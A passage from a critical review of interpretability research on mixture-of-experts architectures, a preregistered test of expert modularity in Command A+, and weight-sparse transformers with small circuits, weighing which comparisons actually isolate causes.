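Counting the active neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as draws from a normal distribution, which makes the inputs to its neurons roughly normal too, with some mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected number of active neurons in an expert with D neurons is then

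D · Φ(μ/s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/s = −1.5 should have about 137 active neurons, and one with μ/s = −1 about 325. The router prefers the first. In practice, the new routing rule reduced the average number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

To test the design, Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on the written moves of chess games. The moves determine which piece stands on which square, so the right answers are known. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, there are 768 facts to look for. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the neuron that best identifies each fact, averaged over all the facts. *Reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact.

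| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, GELU, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary experts, new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Ordinary experts, ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
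| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

The four rows from "Ordinary experts" to "MoE-X" change one ingredient at a time. ReLU accounts for nearly all of the improvement in reconstruction, while the new router adds only about 0.01. Neither changes coverage much. ReLU slightly lowered both scores in the dense model, so its benefit seems to depend on having experts. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

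The last row is less favorable to the design. The main MoE-X model started with weights copied from a trained dense model. When the researchers trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer. They argue that training from scratch puts the experts at a disadvantage because each one sees only about a quarter of the tokens. They may be right, and training MoE-X from scratch for four times as long would test this directly. The current results don't show how much of the main model's high score comes from its architecture and how much from its starting weights.

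The expert models also have four times as many neurons as the dense model. The researchers matched the active parameters, which gave the expert models eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 in all, against 4,096 in the dense model. Coverage is calculated from the best neuron for each fact, which favors the larger pool. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that coverage rises when a dense layer gets wider. The design is partly meant to provide more neurons, but measuring how much routing adds would require a comparison with a dense model of 16,384 neurons.

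Yang and colleagues conclude from the low scores of SoLU and Monet that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence. They suggest that Monet scores low because its experts share parts and so cannot act independently. However, they scored individual neurons, while Park and colleagues had claimed that whole experts are monosemantic, so the measure doesn't test that claim directly. Still, researchers rarely test somebody else's interpretable architecture, and in this case the advantage that Monet's designers reported did not appear on another measure.

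The team also trained MoE-X on ordinary text. They scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons with the same kind of description test that Korznikov and colleagues used, on passages that covered the full range of activation strengths. The smaller MoE-X model did about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, and the larger one did better. But the larger model had 555 million active parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small, so its better result also reflects its size.

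### Single neurons without an activation function

The smallest possible expert is one neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built a layer from such experts and removed their activation function. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and keeps the highest-scoring few, 128 per token in the main experiments. In the largest models, this is less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters. If z is the layer's input, neuron i reads it along a direction aᵢ and writes along a direction bᵢ, so

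output = Σ gᵢ (aᵢ · z) bᵢ,

where gᵢ is the neuron's gate, which is zero for every neuron that the gating network didn't choose.

For a fixed set of gates, the layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Schug predicted that this would make the layer easier to analyze, because one can study that matrix with ordinary linear algebra. But the gates also depend on the input. If the input z doubled, the gates would double too, and the output would be four times as large. The matrix describes what the layer does once the neurons are selected, but explaining why those neurons were selected is harder and requires analyzing the gating network.

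Schug gives good evidence that the new layer performs well. He trained language models with five kinds of layer at four computing budgets. At equal computation, the new layer was competitive with or better than dense layers, ordinary experts and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. At the largest budget, he also changed one part of the layer at a time. Adding an activation function raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, while substituting PEER's router raised it only to 18.3. These experiments don't show whether leaving out the activation function also makes the layer more interpretable.

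The interpretability results come from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Schug recorded the gates for every token in a sample of unseen stories and looked for tokens with similar gates. Character names formed a cluster near the pronouns, and punctuation marks formed their own clusters. The nearest matches for "dog" in one sentence included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", along with one "robot". The matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it.

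He then tested whether the gates affect what the model recalls. In the stories turtles are slow, so the model should complete "The turtle was" with "slow". He replaced the gates at the noun with those from a sentence about a different noun, and measured how far the prediction moved toward that noun's adjective, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). The effects were moderate, and stronger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction.

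Schug did not run the same analysis on a baseline architecture. An ordinary transformer also represents "dog" and "kitten" similarly, so a search for similar activations in one of its layers might give much the same clusters. The design may also contribute to the similarities, because the gating network scores neurons by combining two sets of shared keys, much as Monet combines halves. Schug found that neurons with a key in common tend to be active together. He compared whole patterns of gates, so the study offers little evidence about what any single neuron represents.

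### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, instead left the original model unchanged and trained new layers to imitate its MLP layers. The usual tool for this is a transcoder, a very wide layer with few active neurons. Transcoders often imitate the original layer poorly, because an output built from K active neurons can vary in at most K directions.

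Their Mixture of Decoders layer keeps all of the original layer's hidden neurons active and makes the experts sparse instead. The experts share the same output weights, and each expert multiplies the coordinates of the result by its own set of factors. For GPT-2, 21,490 experts with separate output weights would need about 51 billion parameters per layer, while the shared version needs about 19 million. The researchers proved that if none of an expert's factors is zero, its outputs can vary in as many directions as the shared weights allow.

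Oldfield and colleagues gave their layers the same number of parameters as a transcoder and tested both on four language models with up to three billion parameters. The new layers preserved the original models' predictions better at every level of sparsity. The two were roughly equally interpretable, both when the researchers looked for single experts that identify known topics and when they amplified experts to steer the model's text. These results support their claim that the design makes the imitation more accurate without an evident loss of interpretability.

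These tests show when an expert is active and roughly what it promotes. But each expert still works on thousands of hidden neurons that are always active, so its internal computation may be as hard to follow as the original layer's.

### Separating the experts from the routing rule

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tests single-neuron experts with a router that places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and activates the experts whose directions are closest to each token's. The paper calls the experts monosemantic because each one reads along one direction and writes along one direction. But an ordinary neuron does this too, and a single direction can carry several features. Indeed, when the researchers inspected 8,192 experts, they judged about 15% to be clearly monosemantic and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

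Some experts have specific effects. Blocking one expert associated with time reduced the probability of time-related words by 34%, and blocking one associated with places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connecting words had almost no effect. As a control, the researchers blocked randomly chosen experts, which changed nothing. This control is weak because only 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts are active on a token, so a randomly chosen expert has about a 99% chance of already being inactive. A better control would block a random expert from among the active ones.

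In the most informative comparison, an ordinary linear router replaced the geometric one and steering still worked, so steering doesn't depend on the geometric router. Pushing the linear router toward an expert for places raised the probability of place words by 293%, while pushing the geometric router toward an expert for time raised the probability of time words by 107%. Because the categories differ, these figures don't show which router gives stronger control.

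The researchers argue that the geometric router still has an advantage because one can read an expert's function from its position without running any text through the model. However, they found most of their labels by checking which words an expert's output direction promotes, which works with any router.

The study included no dense model, so it can't establish that the benefit comes from the experts instead. Arora and colleagues switched an ordinary Llama model's answers about state capitals by changing single neurons, so precise control may not require experts either.

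### Which comparisons isolate a cause

Most of these papers contain at least one comparison that changes a single ingredient, but few of those comparisons measure interpretability:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Monet and a dense model | Experts, activation function, training penalty, shared routing | Selective removal of knowledge |
| MoE-X and a dense model | Experts, number of neurons, ReLU, router, starting weights | Recovery of the chess board |
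| MoE-X with and without ReLU | ReLU | Recovery of the chess board |
| Single-neuron experts with and without an activation function | Activation function | Prediction error only |
| Mixture of Decoders and transcoders | Form of the layer, at equal parameters | Accuracy, topic detection and steering |
| Geometric and linear routers | Router | Steering, in different categories |

Yang and colleagues produced the best-isolated gain in interpretability, from 0.734 to 0.829, by putting ReLU inside ordinary experts. This result concerns activation sparsity within experts, and it fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that neurons are easier to describe when very few are kept active. Monet and the single-neuron designs were meant to show that smaller experts are more interpretable, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of expert size. To test it, one could train models with the same total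 number of neurons and the same number active per token, divide the neurons into experts of 1, 16, 256 or 2,048 neurons each, and score every model on the chess board.

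## A preregistered test of whether groups of experts are separate modules

Park and colleagues showed that deleting Monet's experts for one subject mostly damages its performance on that subject, but they had designed Monet to have such experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, asked whether an ordinary mixture-of-experts model develops separable groups of experts on its own. They tested Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere that has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them per token. In each layer, the router picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and one additional expert is always on.

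If a group of experts is a module for Arabic, disabling it should badly damage the model's Arabic and largely spare its other languages. Salomone and colleagues chose six groups and set a pass mark before disabling any of them. Only the Arabic group passed both the original test and a stricter one.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

They first ran labeled texts through the model and recorded how much each expert was used. For each of six topics (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they picked the 16 experts with the highest lift. Lift usually means an expert's share of the routing on one kind of text divided by its share overall. They called each set of 16 a family and predicted that it would be a module for its own topic, which required two things:

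1. The damage to the family's own topic (the on-target effect) must exceed a random null. They disabled 16 randomly chosen experts about ten times and set the bar at the average damage plus two standard deviations.
2. The worst damage to any other topic (the off-target effect) must be at most a third of the on-target effect.

Not everything in the final analysis was part of this plan:

| Part of the test | Status |
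|---|---|
| Six families and the topic of each | Frozen before any family was disabled |
| Random null and one-third limit | Fixed before the effects of disabling the families were known |
| Point rule (both conditions applied to the measured averages) | Described as preregistered |
| Conservative rule (both conditions applied to confidence intervals) | Not described as preregistered |
| Wikipedia articles as a second set of texts for the languages | Not described as preregistered |
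| Four ways of measuring damage | Apparently expanded once the verdicts turned out to depend on the measure |

The headline result, one module out of six, depends on two additions to the preregistered test: the conservative rule and the Wikipedia articles. Both made the test harder to pass, which makes the Arabic family's success more convincing. They give less support to the paper's other claim, that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", because more candidates will fail if researchers keep adding stricter tests.

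Salomone and colleagues name no public registry and don't say when the freeze took place. They released the list of families in a code repository, which would establish the date if the list was there before the experiments began. Without such a record, readers can't check that the freeze came before the experiments.

### Disabling a family

To disable a family, the researchers set its experts' router scores to minus infinity. The softmax then gives these experts zero weight, and the router picks its eight from the remaining 112 and rescales their weights. The model still runs eight experts on every token. If this removes two of a token's usual eight, the router's ninth and tenth choices replace them, so the test measures how much worse the substitutes are.

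If the router used all experts equally, a random set of 16 would displace one of a token's eight experts on average. The Arabic family should displace more than that on Arabic text, because the researchers chose experts that are used there. Part of the family's advantage over random sets may therefore come from disrupting more of the computation. A random set used as much as the family on Arabic text would be a stricter comparison.

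The way they defined the families may also hide modules. A family seems to be one list of 16 expert numbers applied throughout the model, because they masked each family in every layer and identify the two experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic families as 30 and 86, without naming a layer. But the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. If expert 30 handles Arabic in five layers and other things in the remaining 27, the mask removes those other functions too. Families chosen separately in each layer might be more selective.

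Broad topics may also be the wrong thing to look for. Herbst and colleagues concluded from their automatic labels that experts perform narrow tasks. If so, the 16 experts most specific to mathematics could have no shared function.

### From the measurements to the verdicts

The main results measure damage as the rise in cross-entropy loss (−ln p). For languages, this is the loss on Wikipedia articles, and for the other topics it is the loss on correct answers to test problems. The ratio in the table is the worst off-target effect divided by the on-target effect:

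| Family | On-target effect (95% interval) | Random null | Worst off-target effect | Ratio | Point rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
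| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Disabling the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about six. The loss on English rose by 0.43, which is 24% of the Arabic increase and well under a third. Five of the six families beat the random null, so most of the verdicts depend on selectivity.

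Three families passed the point rule, including Spanish by a narrow margin, and code narrowly failed. The rounded figures put Spanish exactly at the limit of one third (0.43/1.29), but it passed by 0.002 before rounding. For code to pass, its off-target effect had to be at most a third of 0.49, or about 0.16, and it was 0.009 too high.

The conservative rule takes the least favorable end of each interval. The low end of the on-target effect must exceed the null, and the high end of the off-target effect must be below a third of that low end. For Arabic, the limit is 1.73/3 = 0.58, and the effect on English is safely below it. For Spanish, the limit is 1.23/3 = 0.41, and the measured off-target effect of 0.43 is already above it. For mathematics, the limit is 0.11 and the measured off-target effect is 0.08, so it fails only because the upper end of that effect's interval, which the paper's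 table doesn't give, is too high.

When a family fails this rule, as mathematics did, the data haven't established its selectivity to this standard, but the family isn't necessarily entangled with other topics. The rule assumes that both measurements err in the unfavorable direction at once, which is unlikely. A single interval for the difference between the off-target effect and a third of the on-target effect would be a fairer test, and mathematics might have passed it.

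A more serious problem is that neither rule compares off-target damage with the damage from disabling random experts, although disabling any 16 experts does some damage. Disabling the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but the random null for Arabic is 0.64, so the damage that counts against the Spanish family is within the range that random experts produce. The same is true of the mathematics family's effect on general reasoning (0.08 against 0.19). Only the code family's effect on mathematics is larger than its null, and only slightly (0.17 against 0.15).

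Salomone and colleagues attribute the failure of Spanish to the experts it shares with Arabic. The two families share two experts, which is the average overlap between two random sets of 16 experts out of 128 (16 × 16/128 = 2). They also acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of the shared experts.

The Arabic result is much stronger, but the table compares languages only with other languages, so it doesn't show whether disabling the Arabic family also damages mathematics. The researchers suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, but Chinese does too, and it clearly fails the test. They concede that they can't say why Arabic is special.

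### Changing the texts and the measure

On their first set of language texts, translated passages from a collection called FLoRes-200, disabling the Spanish family had a clearly selective effect. On the Wikipedia articles, Spanish fell to the borderline. For mathematics and code, the researchers kept the same families and changed what they measured:

| Family | Measure | On-target effect | Worst off-target effect | Ratio |
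|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Fall in accuracy | 0.16 | 0.11 (general) | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Rise in loss on correct answers | 0.37 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | Fall in accuracy | 0.00 | – | – |
| Code | Rise in loss on the problem text | 1.29 | 0.62 (mathematics) | 0.48 |
| Code | Rise in loss on correct answers | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |

Salomone and colleagues explain the reversal for mathematics by saying that mathematics and general questions draw on the same experts when the model has to work out an answer, but that predicting the text of a given answer needs less reasoning. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are too imprecise to support it. They come from 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions, so the drops in accuracy amount to four problems and about nine questions.

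The accuracy result for code is also weak evidence. Accuracy didn't change, but one run on 60 programming problems is too little to show that the model doesn't need these experts. The losses are more informative, and they show that the code family is far from selective on the problem text.

### Checks on the method

The main experiments used a compressed version of Command A+ that stores its expert weights as 4-bit numbers, which might have blurred the differences between experts. The researchers therefore repeated the tests at full precision. The on-target effect for Arabic was 1.81, almost the same as before, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the conservative rule. Spanish had passed the point rule by 0.002 but now failed it by 0.015, so the number of families passing that rule fell from three to two out of six. Although this count was not stable, compression doesn't explain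 the results.

To check that their method could find the effect where it was known to be present, the researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control, because earlier work had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. They compared sets of heavily used experts by their overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In Qwen3, the overlap was 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates languages from tasks much less.

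This shows that the researchers can detect separation in routing, but not that their ablation test would detect a module, because they report no ablations on Qwen3. The control also seems to use different sets from the ones they disabled, since the Arabic and Spanish families overlap by only 2/30, or 0.07.

The test had no negative control, such as families built from arbitrary divisions of similar text, to show how often it finds modules that aren't there. The random null is also imprecise because it uses only ten draws, so the true standard deviation could be about 1.8 times the estimate. This matters little for Arabic, at 1.80 against 0.64, but it does matter for Chinese, at 0.63 against 0.42. All the results come from a single model.

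### The earlier finding about languages and tasks

The positive control reproduced a result that Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*. They compared how often the router activates each expert on general English text, on text in other languages, and on mathematical or medical text. For example, an expert active on 10% of general tokens and 45% of mathematical ones has a difference of 0.35. When they counted experts with a difference above 0.3 as specialized, no expert in any of four models was specialized for both a task and other languages.

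This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds, because so few experts qualify as specialized. In the 16 middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, nine of 512 experts were specialized for mathematics. If one in 20 of the 512 were specialized for other languages, and the two specializations were unrelated, only about half an expert would be expected to have both, so finding none would not be surprising.

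Bandarkar and colleagues also boosted the mathematics experts in the middle layers of three models, which raised average accuracy on mathematics problems in other languages by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. This suggests that the experts contribute to mathematics across languages, although the researchers tuned the settings for each model.

Bandarkar and colleagues could disable many of the multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much harm. Performance dropped sharply when they disabled multilingual experts in the early and late layers or task experts in the middle layers. These results suggest that the effects of masking should be measured separately for different layers, but masking the same expert numbers in every layer of Command A+ combines them.

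### Whether heavily used experts matter

Developers who remove experts to make a model smaller often assume that an expert's routing statistics indicate its importance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption on OLMoE and two other models. At each of 200 token positions in a layer, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the router uses them. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded the change in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic indicates importance, removing the highest-ranked expert's output should change the loss more on average.

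They tried four statistics on five layers of each model, for a total of 60 comparisons. None met their standard, which required two statistical tests to agree after a correction for multiple comparisons. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its direction varied from layer to layer.

Redundancy explains much of this. In the first ten layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight active experts from any one tested layer raised the loss by at most 0.083 on average. If removing seven makes so little difference, no statistic can predict well which one matters. In the last layer, the average rise was 0.43, mostly due to a minority of tokens.

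To show that their method could have detected a relationship, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with the router's weight for the specific token instead of an average over many texts. In OLMoE's last layer, they found a difference of 0.231 standard deviations, with p = 0.0013 on the first test. But the second test gave p = 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed a difference of 0.222 in another model because the second test missed its threshold. By the same standard, they should dismiss this one too. The study makes a strong relationship unlikely, but it can't exclude a weak one.

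This is compatible with the results for Command A+, where five of the six families chosen by routing did more damage when removed than random experts did. Engmann and colleagues removed one expert from one layer, which leaves the rest of the model to compensate, while Salomone and colleagues removed 16 from every layer. Salomone and colleagues also found redundancy among the experts that all the topics use most. Masking up to 32 of these lowered accuracy on the general questions by only about 0.11, roughly the same as removing the 16 mathematics experts.

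Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found signs of redundancy when they compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B. They asked both models to complete 906 simple facts and associations, such as the language of a country, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. They then disabled the parts that contributed most to the answers:

| Parts disabled | Fall in OLMoE's score | Fall in OLMo-7B's score |
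|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 35% | 96% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9% | 50% |

They concluded that sparse routing spreads knowledge across more components. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing, because OLMoE also trained on twice as much text, from a different mix of sources, and has half as many layers. The large difference for attention heads is a reason to suspect these other factors, because the heads are outside the expert layers. The researchers also disabled neurons and heads rather than whole experts, so they didn't test whether experts are modules. Still, if several components in expert models hold the same knowledge, disabling a family will reveal only the part of its work that nothing else can take over.

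### Modules produced by training

Researchers can also train a model to have modules. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied each layer of a small language model four times and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They trained each copy on its own kind of sentence, using 3,055 examples that another model had labeled, and then taught a router to choose among them. Finally, they trained the whole system on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels, and the specialization largely survived.

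Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Salomone and colleagues were looking for this selective pattern, but it was less clear in other cases. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every test, and some tasks in a broad reasoning benchmark depended on several experts.

Specialization also depended on the design of the experts. When each expert was a copy of the whole layer, including attention, specialization was clear in all five models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. When the experts were only MLP layers, as in most expert models, it did not appear at some model sizes.

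Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, used no labels, reasoning that the tokens in one document usually share a subject. During training, their router first selects a pool of experts for the whole document, based on its average scores for each expert, and then sends each token to eight experts from that pool. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both models have 128 experts per layer, as Command A+ does.

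To test the result, they kept only the experts that the router preferred for a subject and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 12.5% | 3 points | 15 points |

The standard model scores about 42% on MMLU with all its experts, and guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points removes most of its advantage over guessing. With all experts present, EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests. This well-controlled comparison indicates that expert layers alone don't produce this kind of modularity, and that the way the router is trained makes a large difference.

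EMO would also make a better positive control for the test used on Command A+, because its modules have shown up when experts are deleted and not only in routing. However, Salomone and colleagues removed a family of experts to see whether the model needs it for its topic, while the EMO researchers kept only a small group to see whether it is enough. The EMO researchers didn't report how well the experts kept for mathematics do on history, so we don't know how exclusive each group is to its subject.

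## Setting most weights to zero: smaller circuits, and doubts about whether they are real

TopK and expert layers limit which neurons are active on a given token. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the connections between neurons, training small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They predicted that such a model would use a small, separate circuit for each task, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. This is a same-paper hypothesis, because the prediction and result appeared together. Three months later, a replication also found smaller circuits in most cases, but gave reasons to doubt that the models use them.

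### Few connections instead of few active neurons

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every channel of the hidden state, where a channel is one of the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so the network can spread a concept over hundreds of channels. If each neuron has only a few dozen connections, spreading a concept uses up connections needed for other things, so training should favor keeping each concept in a few channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls this expectation the project's "central research bet."

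Weight sparsity limits each neuron to a few fixed connections, but the neuron can still be active on many tokens. A TopK model instead has activation sparsity, so few neurons are active on any token, though each can connect to every channel. Expert layers are not weight-sparse, because almost all their weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues also added some activation sparsity, allowing one activation in four to be nonzero. A little helped, but more worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

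### Interference weights

Sparse weights might also solve a problem that would remain even if researchers could find every feature in an ordinary network. Suppose the next layer only has to read back each of the three features stored in two neurons, 120 degrees apart. The effective weight from each feature to its own readout is 1, which is useful. But the effective weight from each feature to the other two readouts is −0.5, because the directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They are real connections, but they don't help the model and may harm it. In their more realistic toy networks, interference weights could be as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights doesn't remove the interference.

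Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a trained one-layer transformer. One of its strongest direct connections from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues then tried to remove the interference. They rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million effective weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and deleted those with the least effect on the predictions. Deleting 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But when they kept only 1%, roughly the original number of weights, the model performed much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the effective weights were helpful on average. Filtering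 an ordinary model therefore left tens of millions of connections to interpret. They suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter.

Gao and colleagues avoid the filtering step by training the model with few connections from the start. This guarantees sparse connections between neurons and channels, but it guarantees them between features only if each neuron or channel represents one feature, which training may not produce.

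### Training, tasks and pruning

At each training step, the optimizer updates all the weights. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the procedure gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code.

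To measure circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform it. They divided the model into nodes, meaning single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Each node has a learned mask that either keeps the node or fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The search adjusts the masks to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. It then finds the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about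 86% for the right answer. The researchers tuned the search separately for every model and task. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores to improve its calibration, though they called the justification for this step unclear.

Their main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. When they compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss.

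They also tested whether the circuits were necessary by fixing only each circuit's nodes at their averages, which severely damaged performance on the task. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen nodes, like the random null in the study of Command A+, would show how much of this damage is specific to the circuit.

Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later,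 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the heavy computation and the limit on size as unsolved.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow from start to finish:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match. The query is practically constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening mark.
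3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the current token.
4. A positive signal raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, which are about a fifth of the 41 connections between its two neurons and two attention channels and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They also looked at one of its nodes across all the training data. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a good example, and others showed less clear patterns.

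The other circuits they studied closely are harder to trace. In the bracket task, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out of the explanation have another 1,217. They chose three circuits in all, because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### How much of the result is counting

The 16-fold figure can mislead, because a model with few nonzero weights has few edges to count. Suppose a circuit in a dense model has 100 nodes that each read from 100 others, giving 10,000 edges. Suppose the sparse model uses 250 nodes that each read from 250 others, with one weight in 100 nonzero. If the nonzero weights are spread evenly, about 625 of the 62,500 possible edges exist. The sparse circuit would then have 16 times fewer edges, but few people would call it simpler, because it would have two and a half times as many nodes.

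The pruning method adds to the problem because it removes nodes, not edges. Every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as part of the circuit, whether or not the task needs it. This inflates the edge count most in the dense model.

A study of image classifiers shows that edge counts can fall without circuits becoming simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and then trained it further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of image, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's own decisions about that kind, and compared circuits that did so equally well:

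| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights, above shuffled weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Weights in the circuits, relative to the dense model | 1 | About 1/3 | About 1/9 |
| Share of all nodes in the average circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The circuits kept close to 30% and 10% of their weights, as they would have if pruning had removed weights evenly without otherwise changing the circuits. They had slightly more nodes than before, and circuits for different images overlapped just as much. The weights became more modular but the computation did not, much as Béna and Goodman found in their two-part network.

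This doesn't show that the OpenAI result is also just an artifact of counting, because Zhang removed weights from a network that had already learned to use them. Zhang hypothesizes that a network trained with sparse weights from the start can organize its computation around that constraint, and proposes testing this by training the same vision transformer that way.

Sparse connections may not require a new architecture either. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated the weight matrices of existing models as products of two sparse matrices, which creates new units with few connections. On GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits built from these units needed fewer edges and units than circuits from rival methods for about the same change in the model's loss. Exact factorizations into dense matrices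 did not give the same advantage. The sparsity constraint again partly determines the number of edges, but it affects the number of units less directly.

Small circuits can also arise without sparse weights. In the TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues, circuits of at most 50 neurons could reproduce 14 of 15 predictions almost fully, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas a circuit in the OpenAI study has to work for a whole task.

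### Predictions that don't depend on counting edges

The bracket task gives better evidence than the edge count because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict mistakes by the complete model. According to them, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list.

This method should fail when the context is long. With one opening bracket in 10 tokens the average is 0.1, and with two it is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would tell a flat list from a nested one. But with two opening brackets in 40 tokens the average is 0.05, which is below the threshold, and the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. The complete model made this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

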